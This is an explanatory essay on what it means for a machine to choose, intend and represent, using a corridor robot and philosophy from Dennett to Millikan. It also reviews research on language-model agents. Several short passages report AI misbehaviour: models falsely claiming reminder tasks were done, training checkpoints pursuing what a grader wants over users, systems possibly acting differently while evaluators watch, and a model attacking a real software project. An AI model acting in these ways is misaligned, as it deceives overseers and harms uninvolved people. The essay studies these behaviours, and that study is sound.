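The intention ends when the robot detects success, even if the detection is mistaken. If the robot's position estimate were wrong, the driving node would switch off in the wrong place, much as a person stops looking for their keys after picking up someone else's. The model demonstrates well that persistence and stopping can both come from continuous dynamics, without a stored symbol. It is less informative about planning ahead, which Tekülve and Schöner say it handles only in a rudimentary way.

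### Measuring commitment from outside

In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) try to define intentional action without referring to inner states. They use five statistical measures of how an agent's actions relate to its environment and to its earlier actions.

| Feature | What it measures | Score expected of intentional action |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | How uncertain the next action is, given the current events | High |
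| Control | How far events made the action less likely, although it still occurred | High |
| Memory | How much past actions reveal about the next one | High |
| Endogeny | How little any single event reveals about the next action, given the last one | High |
| Complexity | How much events reveal together but not separately | High |

One measure of control is log₂[*p*(action | event) / *p*(action)], which is negative when an event makes an action less likely. For example, seeing a $20 bill on the way to work makes a person less likely to keep walking, so the value is negative if they walk past it. An example of complexity is a gate that outputs "true" if exactly one of its two inputs is true, so that neither input alone reveals anything about the output.

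Memory alone cannot capture commitment to a goal, as the corridor shows, although Pandžić and colleagues present it as their way of doing so. Suppose half the runs start on even ticks and half on odd ticks, and an observer records the values and the robot's first four moves. The shuttling robot always reverses its last move, and the robot with the register always repeats it. Each robot's last move therefore completely determines its next, so both score 1 bit for memory. Their conflict scores differ. The shuttling robot scores 0 bits because the current values determine its move, while the robot with the register scores 1 bit because it might be going either way whatever the current values are.

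However, a clock robot wound at random to go left or right would also score 1 bit on both measures, even though it has no commitment to anything. Pandžić and colleagues say that no single feature is sufficient and that intention is a matter of degree. They have not yet tested the account on data, but they predict that agents which plan with a model of the world will score highest on control, memory, endogeny and complexity. They also intend to add distracting events to the tests, which would help because the clock robot would never respond to them.

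### Do language-model agents keep to a goal?

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio to test whether such agents keep to a goal. Each agent's opening instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails that put pressure on it to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch. The researchers ran every test with 20 random seeds and scored *goal drift* from 0 to 1. An agent scored 0.2 if it put 80% of its budget into shares that matched its goal without pressure, but only 60% under pressure.

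When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents that this goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Most drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. They were also worse at selling the shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, never buying the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit.

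*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first test on newer models, with 10 seeds each. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which had also been in the earlier study, the models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a version with a 32-quarter temporary goal, most models correctly identified their current goal and put new money into the right shares, but failed to sell the old ones.

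Low drift is therefore ambiguous, because an agent under steady pressure can keep to its goal by repeating what it did before, as the clock robot does. Arike and colleagues found some evidence that agents copy patterns like this. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, drift mostly fell, but when they filled it with examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies, drift rose. They call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Tests in which the agent has to change its behaviour to keep its goal are better evidence of commitment, and at least GPT-5.1 did well on those.

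### Is a stored plan only memory?

One might object that the register adds only memory. The clock robot stores a count of its steps, and nobody thinks it is committed to anything. Why should a cell containing the word "charger" be different?

Storing a choice is not enough to make an agent keep to it. The language-model agents had access to their instructions throughout, and some still drifted from them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, likewise found that agents moving around grid worlds described in text often represented information about the situation and the value of their options more reliably than they acted on it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, adds that even a lasting intention doesn't determine when the agent should act on it.

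A chatbot that replies "I will remind you tomorrow", for example, may not run again until the user writes to it, because a promise in the transcript cannot by itself restart the program. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) tested language models on 293 requests of this kind. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models made empty promises or falsely reported the job as done in 45.9% of their replies, compared with 4.4% for the more advanced GPT-6.1 Sol. Even when given a suitable tool, every model sometimes promised a reminder without calling the tool.

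*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* comes closest to the experiment with the register. Arjmandi (2026) built a game-playing agent in which ordinary code stored the current plan and made the language model consult it. The agent never abandoned its plan with the store in place, but removing the store raised the abandonment score from 0.00 to 1.00. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from one game and two usable runs without the store, and the agent never completed a level in any version. More importantly, the score measured the agent against the plan that the full system would have adopted. The agent without the store never saw that plan, so its failure to follow it is not surprising.

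Suppose the engineer gives the corridor robot a second register, a log, which also contains "charger" but which no other part reads. Changing the log to "oil" has no effect, but changing the working register to "oil" turns the robot round, unless the charger is better by more than 3. Both registers are memory, but only the working register keeps the robot heading for the charger when a rival is slightly better and lets it switch when a rival is much better. The clock robot's count also keeps it going, but no rival or obstacle could make the robot give up its remaining steps.

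Persistence of this kind is not sufficient either. Many thermostats turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21. Between those temperatures, the heating stays as it was, much as an agent keeps to a choice until the reasons against it are strong enough. But the thermostat never compared the results of heating and not heating, so it has at most the commitment part of Cohen and Levesque's "choice with commitment".

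The philosopher Michael Thompson would reject the search for a stored intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, he thinks that "I intend to make a salad" places the speaker at the planning stage of making a salad, rather than reporting a psychological state. Similarly, "I'm making a salad" places someone who is chopping nuts at a later stage.

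An intention belongs to a course of action. But after one tick, the shuttling robot and the robot with the register have both made the same move to cell 5 for the same reason. Only the robot with the register is on its way to the charger in any robust sense, and the register explains why. An engineer can find whatever unifies a course of action without deciding whether to call it a psychological state.

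The register still meets only part of Bratman's requirement. Suppose a lever in cell 2 opened the gate. Someone set on reaching the charger would treat the closed gate as a problem and go back to pull the lever. The robot would pass the lever on its way to the oil, because its map contains no levers and its register never prompts it to look for a means it has not already worked out.

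## How to tell whether a system really chooses this way

The table robot, whose table has 44 lines, makes the same moves as the chooser robot in every situation in the corridor. An engineer who opens both can see that the chooser robot predicts and the table robot looks its moves up. Most people judging a system can't check this so easily, because they may be able to watch it but not open it, or they may open it and find millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Behaviour alone cannot settle the question, but it is most of the evidence we have about people and animals.

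### Predicting a system by treating it as an agent

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's composition and the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, only the physical stance can predict what it will do. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

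This works on the chooser robot. It has a gate sensor, so it ought to know when the gate closes. It evidently prefers the charger to the oil, and the oil to nothing. Someone who has never seen its program can therefore predict that it will turn round at the closed gate.

Dennett claims that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can predict, reliably and in great variety, by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He answers the objection that this strategy works on everything by saying that, with an object like a lectern, it gives us no predictive power we lacked before. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But we already knew it would stay put, and we picked the belief and the desire to fit.

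The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder problem. Suppose that Martians knew enough physics to predict people as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat. They would not need the intentional stance, so it might seem that from their point of view people have no beliefs. Dennett replies that anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. The Martians might predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors. But if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would be missing something real about the market.

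This reply matters especially for deterministic machines. We could in principle predict everything the chooser robot does from its physics, but that prediction would leave out the fact that a robot made of brass gears, with the same map and the same three values, would turn round at the same gate.

The intentional stance can also predict a system's behavior because of an agent outside that system. One reader of *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a metal ball that seems to act like an agent because a magnet controls it. If a person is holding the magnet, predictions about the ball come true because the person is choosing how it moves.

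### Patterns in a deterministic world

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what the Martians would miss, using a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. In each row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, except for some random errors added by a computer. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few enough errors, it takes far fewer bits to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 ...". Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has found it.

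With ten gates in the corridor, a complete list of the chooser robot's moves has 22,528 lines, but "it goes to the best end it can reach" covers nearly all of them. For the clock robot, "it steps right six times and stops" is just as short as "it goes to the charger", and is also true when the robot starts in cell 2.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Nothing else determines what happens, so this world is deterministic and contains no hidden facts. Some patterns move across the grid and others "eat" them, and people have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such patterns, which could then play chess. An observer could predict its play by calculating the state of trillions of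 cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the computer, but it takes far less work.

Determinism therefore doesn't prevent a system from having the behavioural pattern of an agent. Compressibility is a disputed test of whether a pattern is real. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data science as practised undermines Dennett's justification for the test. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter one, under which a physical system has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This would rule out reading a game of chess into the lectern using an interpretation that already contains all the moves.

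Philosophers disagree about whether a pattern in behaviour has to come from a similar pattern inside the system. Jerry Fodor thought that it did, and that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them. Dennett thinks it does not, because many small processes could together produce orderly behaviour without any of them having that order. A system can also follow a good rule that it does not represent anywhere, just as birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles that birds do not represent.

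A machine that chooses by ranking predicted outcomes goes through a particular internal process. The table robot shows the same pattern of behaviour without that process. Dennett may still be right about belief in general, but finding out whether a machine ranks outcomes requires evidence about its internal workings, either from inspecting them directly or from showing that nothing simpler could have produced the behaviour.

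### The thermostat and the chess computer

A thermostat is the usual test of how far to take the intentional stance. Dennett is willing to say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but admits that this credits it with too much. The same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it hardly has a concept of heat. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and it becomes more natural to say that it has beliefs about this room.

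*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a different test, based on what unites a system's behaviour. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and the paper argues that no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. The ordinary thermostat seems to fail this test, since one mechanism explains every time it switches the heating on. The feedback robot seems to fail it too. The chooser robot comes closer to passing, because its ranking explains both its moves towards the charger and its moves towards the oil, even though these are opposite responses.

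List asks for more than useful predictions. He says we should regard a system as an agent that makes choices only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. He also treats a good explanation as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, and not as what agency consists in. This avoids an awkward consequence of Dennett's view, that a thing could seem to gain or lose beliefs depending on how we interpret it.

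List's rule excludes the thermostat. In List's view, it also excludes a chess computer that always plays its highest-scoring move, because a rule that takes each chess position to exactly one next position would explain the moves equally well. McCarthy would have included the chess computer, because it works out what its moves would lead to and compares the results.

McCarthy's verdict seems better here, for a reason that List mentions in a footnote. To specify *which* next position the rule picks out, we have to write down either an impossibly long table or the words "the one with the highest score", which bring the comparison back in. An engineer could also describe the program's arithmetic step by step, but those steps would include generating the moves, scoring them and finding the largest score. The engineer would then be describing how the computer ranks its options, which is consistent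 with the claim that it ranks them. List may still be right that the computer lacks free will, which is what his rule is mainly about.

### Agent or device?

"Clearly better" is hard to apply without some way of comparing explanations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer one. They describe a *device* by a rule that gives its response to each situation, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues, perhaps with some mistakes. If the two kinds of system are equally likely to begin with, then

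P(agent | moves) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

where *M*ₐ is the probability of the observed moves if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals it might have, and *M*_d is their probability if it is a device, averaged over all the rules it might follow.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. They compared the explanation that the triangle was a device, able to respond only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, with the explanation that it was an agent that wanted one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation was much more likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. They rose to about 98,000 to 1 when it took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was so hard to reach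 by accident. When the triangle made 100 random moves, the probability that it was a device was 92%.

The same method works in the corridor. Suppose a device responds only to whether the gate is open, and an agent prefers either the charger or the oil but will settle for the other. With three possible moves, the probability that the device makes a particular move all *n* times it is in the same situation is 2/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), because we don't know its rule in advance. The probability that the agent makes the best move *n* times out of *n* is 1/(*n* + 1), because we don't know how often it makes mistakes.

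Six steps to the right through an open corridor therefore have a probability of 2/56, or 1/28, for a device. They have a probability of 1/7 for an agent that prefers the charger and 1/448 for one that prefers the oil, which would be making a mistake at every step. The average of the two agents' probabilities is about 0.073.

| What happens | Which robots do this | *M*_d | *M*ₐ | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
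| The gate stays open and the robot steps right six times | All four | 0.036 | 0.073 | 67% |
| The gate closes after two steps and the robot pushes right four more times | Clock, feedback, table | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 11% |
| The gate closes after two steps and the robot steps left six times | Chooser | 0.006 | 0.056 | 90% |

Walking to the charger is weak evidence that a robot chooses, but its response to a closed gate distinguishes the chooser robot from the others. A single ranking explains the chooser's moves whether the gate is open or closed, while a device without a ranking needs a separate rule for each case.

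The 44-line table robot would also score 90%, but it is a false positive because it doesn't compare any outcomes. Orseau and colleagues accept results like this. They point out that the network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo merely reacts to the board, yet "it wants to win" is by far the simplest description of its play. They present their probability as relative to an observer.

A judge can do more about another kind of false positive, which occurs when the agent explanation fits best only because the list of possible devices is incomplete. None of the devices on the grid could sense the direction of a balloon, so a simple feedback robot homing in on one would probably have passed for an agent. The list of possible agents also affects the result. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one, and it counted as an agent only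 when the researchers allowed for agents that sometimes switch goals.

### How much does the goal predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single decision among *n* moves, it is

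MEG = the maximum over *β* of the average of [log *p*_β(move | situation) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *p*_β is the behaviour expected of an agent that pursues the goal with skill *β*. Such an agent makes each move with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × the move's expected utility). If *β* is zero, the agent moves at random, and if *β* is very large, it always makes the best move. Because we try every value of *β*, an agent can score well without being perfect.

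In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, and its predictions have an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

We can do the same for a robot in cell 6 when the gate is open half the time. If the gate is open, going right leads to 10, going left leads to 6 and staying leads to 0. If it is closed, only going left leads to anything. The chooser robot always makes the best move, so it scores the maximum for three moves, log 3 = 1.10. The feedback robot always goes right. The agent that fits it best goes right with a probability of 0.51 when the gate is open and 0.25 when it is closed. That predicts the feedback robot's moves hardly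 better than giving each move a one in three chance, so the feedback robot scores only 0.07. If the gate never closed, both robots would score 1.10.

The measure has some reasonable properties. Multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change it, and it is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues also found that it fell when they made a task easier. They measured the best possible policies for reaching a goal area on a grid with a cliff, and these policies scored lower as the area grew. More ways of behaving would have reached a larger area, so reaching it was weaker evidence of trying to.

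Under this measure, a robot that always made the worst move would score as highly as one that always made the best, because knowing the goal lets us predict both perfectly. To correct this, MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

Some proposed tests don't use a utility function. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose that evaluators score AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and average the scores. They intend the result as a guide to how much human oversight a system needs, and they have not yet validated it. Averaging is a weakness in a test for choosing, because a system with no foresight but full marks on everything else would score 3.2, which falls in the second-highest of their five levels. Chiappetta and Mahari also warn that a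 system might simulate intentional structure while evaluators are watching.

### The objection that everything maximises something

An old objection to methods like these is that, whatever a system does, we can invent a utility function that it maximises. The clock robot, for example, maximises a function that equals 1 if the robot steps right six times and stops, and 0 otherwise. So if having a goal means maximising some utility function, every system has a goal.

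McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system behaves optimally under some description of its supposed beliefs and wants. The description specifies the environment the system supposedly believes it is in and an event it supposedly wants to happen at least once. This description may be trivial. For instance, if the wanted event is equally likely whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal.

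They also find that a system has a description in terms of goals and beliefs that fits only its own behaviour exactly when the system is deterministic. Roughly, if tossing a coin between two moves is optimal, each move is optimal too, so the description also fits a system that always makes the same one. (This can fail if the system has a limited memory.) Determinism is therefore compatible with goals and beliefs, and it is what allows a description in terms of them to specify a system's behaviour completely. But this is true of both the clock robot and the chooser robot, so it cannot distinguish them.

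MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic system gets the maximum score if the goal may refer to the system's own actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes would therefore tell us very little. They solve this by defining goals over other things, such as where the robot ends up, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Either method deals with the clock robot, because its supposed goal, "steps right six times and stops", refers only to the robot's actions and is just a description of its behaviour with the word "wants" put in front.

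The objection therefore shows that maximising *some* function isn't enough for having a goal. We can still compare explanations, because a utility function that merely repeats the behaviour predicts nothing new. But somebody has to decide what the goal may refer to, and if they leave out the thing a system actually pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not evidence that there is none.

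A judge usually also wants to know what a system will do in untested situations. Commenting on jbkjr's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that even if the intentional stance has predicted a system's behaviour in every case we have observed, this doesn't explain why it should do so in a new one. jbkjr replies that we can require the predictions to hold in new situations, but agrees that we would then need further assumptions about how the system works. For example, someone who had only watched the robots in the corridor with the gate open would have had no reason to expect just one of them to turn round. MacDermott and colleagues likewise think that examining a system's mechanism could have advantages over measuring its behaviour, although they considered this less practical in 2024.

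### Looking for plans inside networks

No part of a trained neural network is labelled "prediction", so researchers look for predictions in two steps. First they train a *probe*, a simple program that tries to read some fact, such as the move after next, from the network's internal activity. Then they *intervene*, changing this activity to see whether the network's output changes.

Both steps are necessary because probing alone can give a false positive by finding information that is present but has no effect. A probe would have found "charger" in the corridor robot's unused log as easily as in its working register.

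*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reports evidence that the network that suggests moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero considers later moves when choosing its current one. The network produces a move directly from the position, without a separate search program, so one might expect it to work more like a huge, sophisticated lookup table. In positions where Leela identified a single best line of play, a probe of the network's internal activity could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The researchers also replaced the activity on individual squares with activity from a slightly different position. They found that Leela's choice of its current move depended unusually heavily on the activity at squares where later moves would land.

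This is good evidence that the network represents where a move leads and uses that to choose the move. It is weaker evidence that the network ranks its options, since a network could follow one promising line without comparing it with another. In a 2025 follow-up, Cruz reported that the same network also considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

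*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent had learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. Probes could read from its internal representations, for each square, which way it would move there and which way it would push a box. The researchers could make the agent follow a different route by changing these representations. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving. This is what one would expect if the agent used the time to plan, whereas a lookup table would not benefit from extra time.

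*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a more limited kind of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible last words for the second line before it had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green". Across 25 poems, such interventions produced the new last word about 70% of the time.

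An intervention can also give a false positive. Pushing the idea of "green" into a network hard enough might make it output "green" even if it never plans anything. The change in the earlier words of the line, which now led sensibly to the new ending, is stronger evidence of planning. In the model, the planned word partly determined the steps that led to it, as the predicted charge does in the chooser robot. But a rhyming last word is a goal within the text, and the experiment doesn't show that the model had predicted any effect of its poem on the world or on the reader.

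### Changing what a model believes

We can find a plan in a system without knowing what the plan is for. In the corridor, an engineer could find out by changing one prediction at a time and seeing which change made the robot turn round. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) describes a similar test on language models. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that behaves well might therefore be trying to help its users or trying to get a high score, and its behaviour will look the same as long as the grader gives high scores to the answers that help users.

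The researchers took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader wanted one kind of behaviour and that users or developers wanted another, to see which belief it acted on. Versions from later in the run more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted.

Like closing the gate, this experiment creates a situation in which two explanations that used to predict the same behaviour predict different behaviour. The result would be a false positive if the model had picked up the new behaviour as a habit while learning the belief, and did not use the belief to work out what to do. Swapping the two beliefs partly checks for this. If the model does what the grader supposedly wants in both cases, a fixed habit of behaving in one way cannot explain it.

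Asking a model what it is trying to do would be much easier, but its answer may have little to do with its conduct. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In replays, the model attacked just as often after learning that its target was a real, uninvolved person, though it often judged such an attack harmful when researchers asked about it separately.

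## How an inner state can be about something, and be wrong

The chooser robot stores information about the gate in a single bit of memory, the gate register, which is normally 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. If an engineer writes "gate open" beside this bit on a diagram, the label only describes the bit. We want to know whether anything about the robot makes a 1 *mean* that the gate is open, or whether the register merely changes with the gate, as the water level in a rain barrel changes with the weather.

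Suppose the gate sensor detects light from a lamp on the far side of the gate. When the gate is open, the lamp shines on the sensor, which sets the register to 1. A closed gate blocks the lamp. One afternoon the gate is closed, but sunlight from a window falls on the sensor, so the register holds 1 and the robot sets off from cell 4.

| Tick | Register | Cell now | Predicted next cell | Actual next cell |
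|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The robot goes on pushing in cell 6 until the sun moves or the battery runs out. None of its parts has broken. The light cell detects light, the ranking picks the best predicted result, and the wheels turn as instructed. The natural explanation is that the register was wrong, because it meant that the gate was open when it was closed.

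A theory of content has to allow for mistakes like this. A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others, and many philosophers think nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). If the register could never be wrong, calling it right would mean only that it held a 1.

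The robot cannot discover its mistake. From tick 2 on, it predicts cell 7 and then reads cell 6, but no part of it compares the two. The register can still be wrong, just as people can have false beliefs without ever finding out.

### Why covariation is not enough

The simplest theory, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the *crude causal theory*, is that a state means whatever causes it. Suppose cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat, but tonight a small fox causes it. On this theory, she has not made a mistake, because small foxes also cause her belief and so it meant "a cat or a small fox" all along. Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory makes every apparent error true by adding an "or" to the content. Similarly, the gate register would mean "the gate is open or the sun is on the cell", which was true that afternoon.

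Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, in the sense that there would be no smoke there without a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this *natural meaning* and points out that it cannot be false. If Colleen's spots mean measles in this sense, she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false.

A state might instead mean whatever causes it under normal conditions, which for the register exclude sunlight on the cell. This theory doesn't settle whether the register is about the gate or the lamp's light, because both set it to 1 under normal conditions. Fodor also asked why a state should keep its normal content when conditions are abnormal. Perhaps the register means something different on sunny days.

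So a 1 in the register could mean at least four things. A second test helps distinguish them. Suppose the gate is open, but somebody has fitted a sheet of glass across the gap.

| Possible meaning of a 1 | Gate closed, sun on the cell | Gate open, glass in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The gate is open | False | True |
| The robot can get through at cell 7 | False | False |
| Light is falling on the cell | True | True |
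| The gate is open or the sun is on the cell | True | True |

### Dretske's recipe

In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (1994), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that understanding the mind requires knowing how to make one from parts we already understand. A recipe for cake cannot list a cake as an ingredient, "not even a small cake", as he put it. Similarly, a recipe for thought cannot rely on somebody to interpret the thinker, because interpreting already involves thought, so it cannot rely on the engineer's label either.

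Dretske's first ingredient is *indication*, the relation between a compass and magnetic north. Polar bears live around magnetic north, but a compass does not indicate where polar bears live, and its needle would not follow them if they moved. So a true statement about what a compass indicates can become false if we substitute another description of the same place. Statements about beliefs behave in the same way, as with the person who believes that Jones is harmless but not that the Mad Strangler is. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* sets out the argument that Dretske builds on this:

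1. If ascribing a property to something produces a statement that behaves in this way, the thing has original intentionality.
2. Ascribing to a compass the property of indicating magnetic north produces such a statement.
3. So a compass has original intentionality.

The first premise seems too broad, since it would probably apply to the rain barrel as well. But Dretske wanted an ingredient that was common and easy to understand. A compass, however, cannot be wrong. If someone holds a strong magnet beside it, the needle follows the magnet's field and then indicates that field.

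To explain how a state can be wrong, Dretske added the idea of a *function*. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump, and a state with the function of indicating something may likewise fail to indicate it. Most *teleosemantic* theories, which explain content by functions, hold that a thing's function is whatever natural selection or learning favoured it for doing.

Functions alone do not settle what a state means, as Dretske showed with a marine bacterium that needs to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it line up with the Earth's magnetic field and lead it down to oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it. If the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, this apparent natural mistake is not one, because they performed that function perfectly, just as the light cell correctly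 detected light.

Dretske's final ingredient was learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, summarises the recipe in three conditions:

1. An internal state of type R correlates with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce behaviour of type B when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and the reward connects that state to pecking. The state now controls pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske would say it has come to represent red pellets. He also used this link between indication and control to explain how meaning can affect behaviour. If a red bead later triggers the same state, the bird mistakes it for a red pellet.

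An engineer could follow this recipe by building a corridor robot whose gate register is not connected to its wheels at first. The robot tries moves at random, and a learning rule strengthens whatever leads to a charge. Going right leads to a charge when the register holds 1, so the rule connects the register to the wheels. The rule makes this connection because a 1 has accompanied an open gate, so this robot's register is in error on the sunny afternoon.

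Fodor objected that learning doesn't exclude the wrong causes from a symbol's meaning. Suppose a pupil learns a mental symbol for dogs and, just after the training ends, applies it to a fox. A fox would have triggered the same symbol just before the training ended, so perhaps the pupil had learned a symbol for "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher *meant* the pupil to learn "dog" would be circular, since it uses the teacher's thoughts to explain how a thought can be about something.

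The objection is weaker when the world provides the reward. If the sun had fallen on the cell during training, the robot would have pushed at a closed gate and got no charge, which would have weakened the connection. The register gained control of the wheels despite such cases. But this reply doesn't show whether the register means "the gate is open" or "the robot can get through", because both were true on every rewarded trip.

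Dretske thought that learning could also separate distant causes from nearer ones. If the robot could learn to set the same register by the sound of the hinges, or by any number of other signs, there would be no fixed list of nearer causes for the register to indicate. Philosophers dispute whether this works. Requiring learning also seems to imply that inborn senses cannot be mistaken, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement.

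The learning requirement excludes the original chooser robot, because its designer connected the register to the map. Dennett asked why evolution or design could not make the connection just as well. One answer is that without this requirement, thermostats would have thoughts, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. In 1993, Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks five years earlier.

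### What the users of a state need

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explained what a state is about by starting with the systems that use it. On her theory, a representation passes from a *producer* to one or more *consumers*, and evolution or learning has shaped them to work together. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when danger was nearby, so the splash means there is danger at that place and time.

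More exactly, a representation's content is what it must correspond to for its consumers to do their job in the *Normal* way. Millikan capitalizes "Normal" because it refers to how the consumers succeeded on the occasions that explain why they still exist, regardless of how common those occasions were. The splash can therefore mean danger even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as diving helped often enough. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) similarly takes the content of a monkey's alarm call from the circumstances in which the listeners' response would be appropriate for survival.

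Many representations belong to a system in which changes in the representation correspond to changes in what it represents. The length and direction of a honey bee's waggle dance correspond to how far and in which direction the bees that watch it fly, so one rule maps each possible dance to a nectar location. The corridor robot's cell reading also belongs to such a system, since adding 1 to the number corresponds to moving one cell to the right. Its gate register has only two states, so there is much less structure for a rule to match.

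The consumer of the gate register is the routine that traces each move to its end on the map. That routine can lead the robot to the charger only if the robot can get through at cell 7. Millikan's theory therefore seems to give the register the second meaning in the table. With that meaning, the register is wrong both in the sun and when there is glass in the gap.

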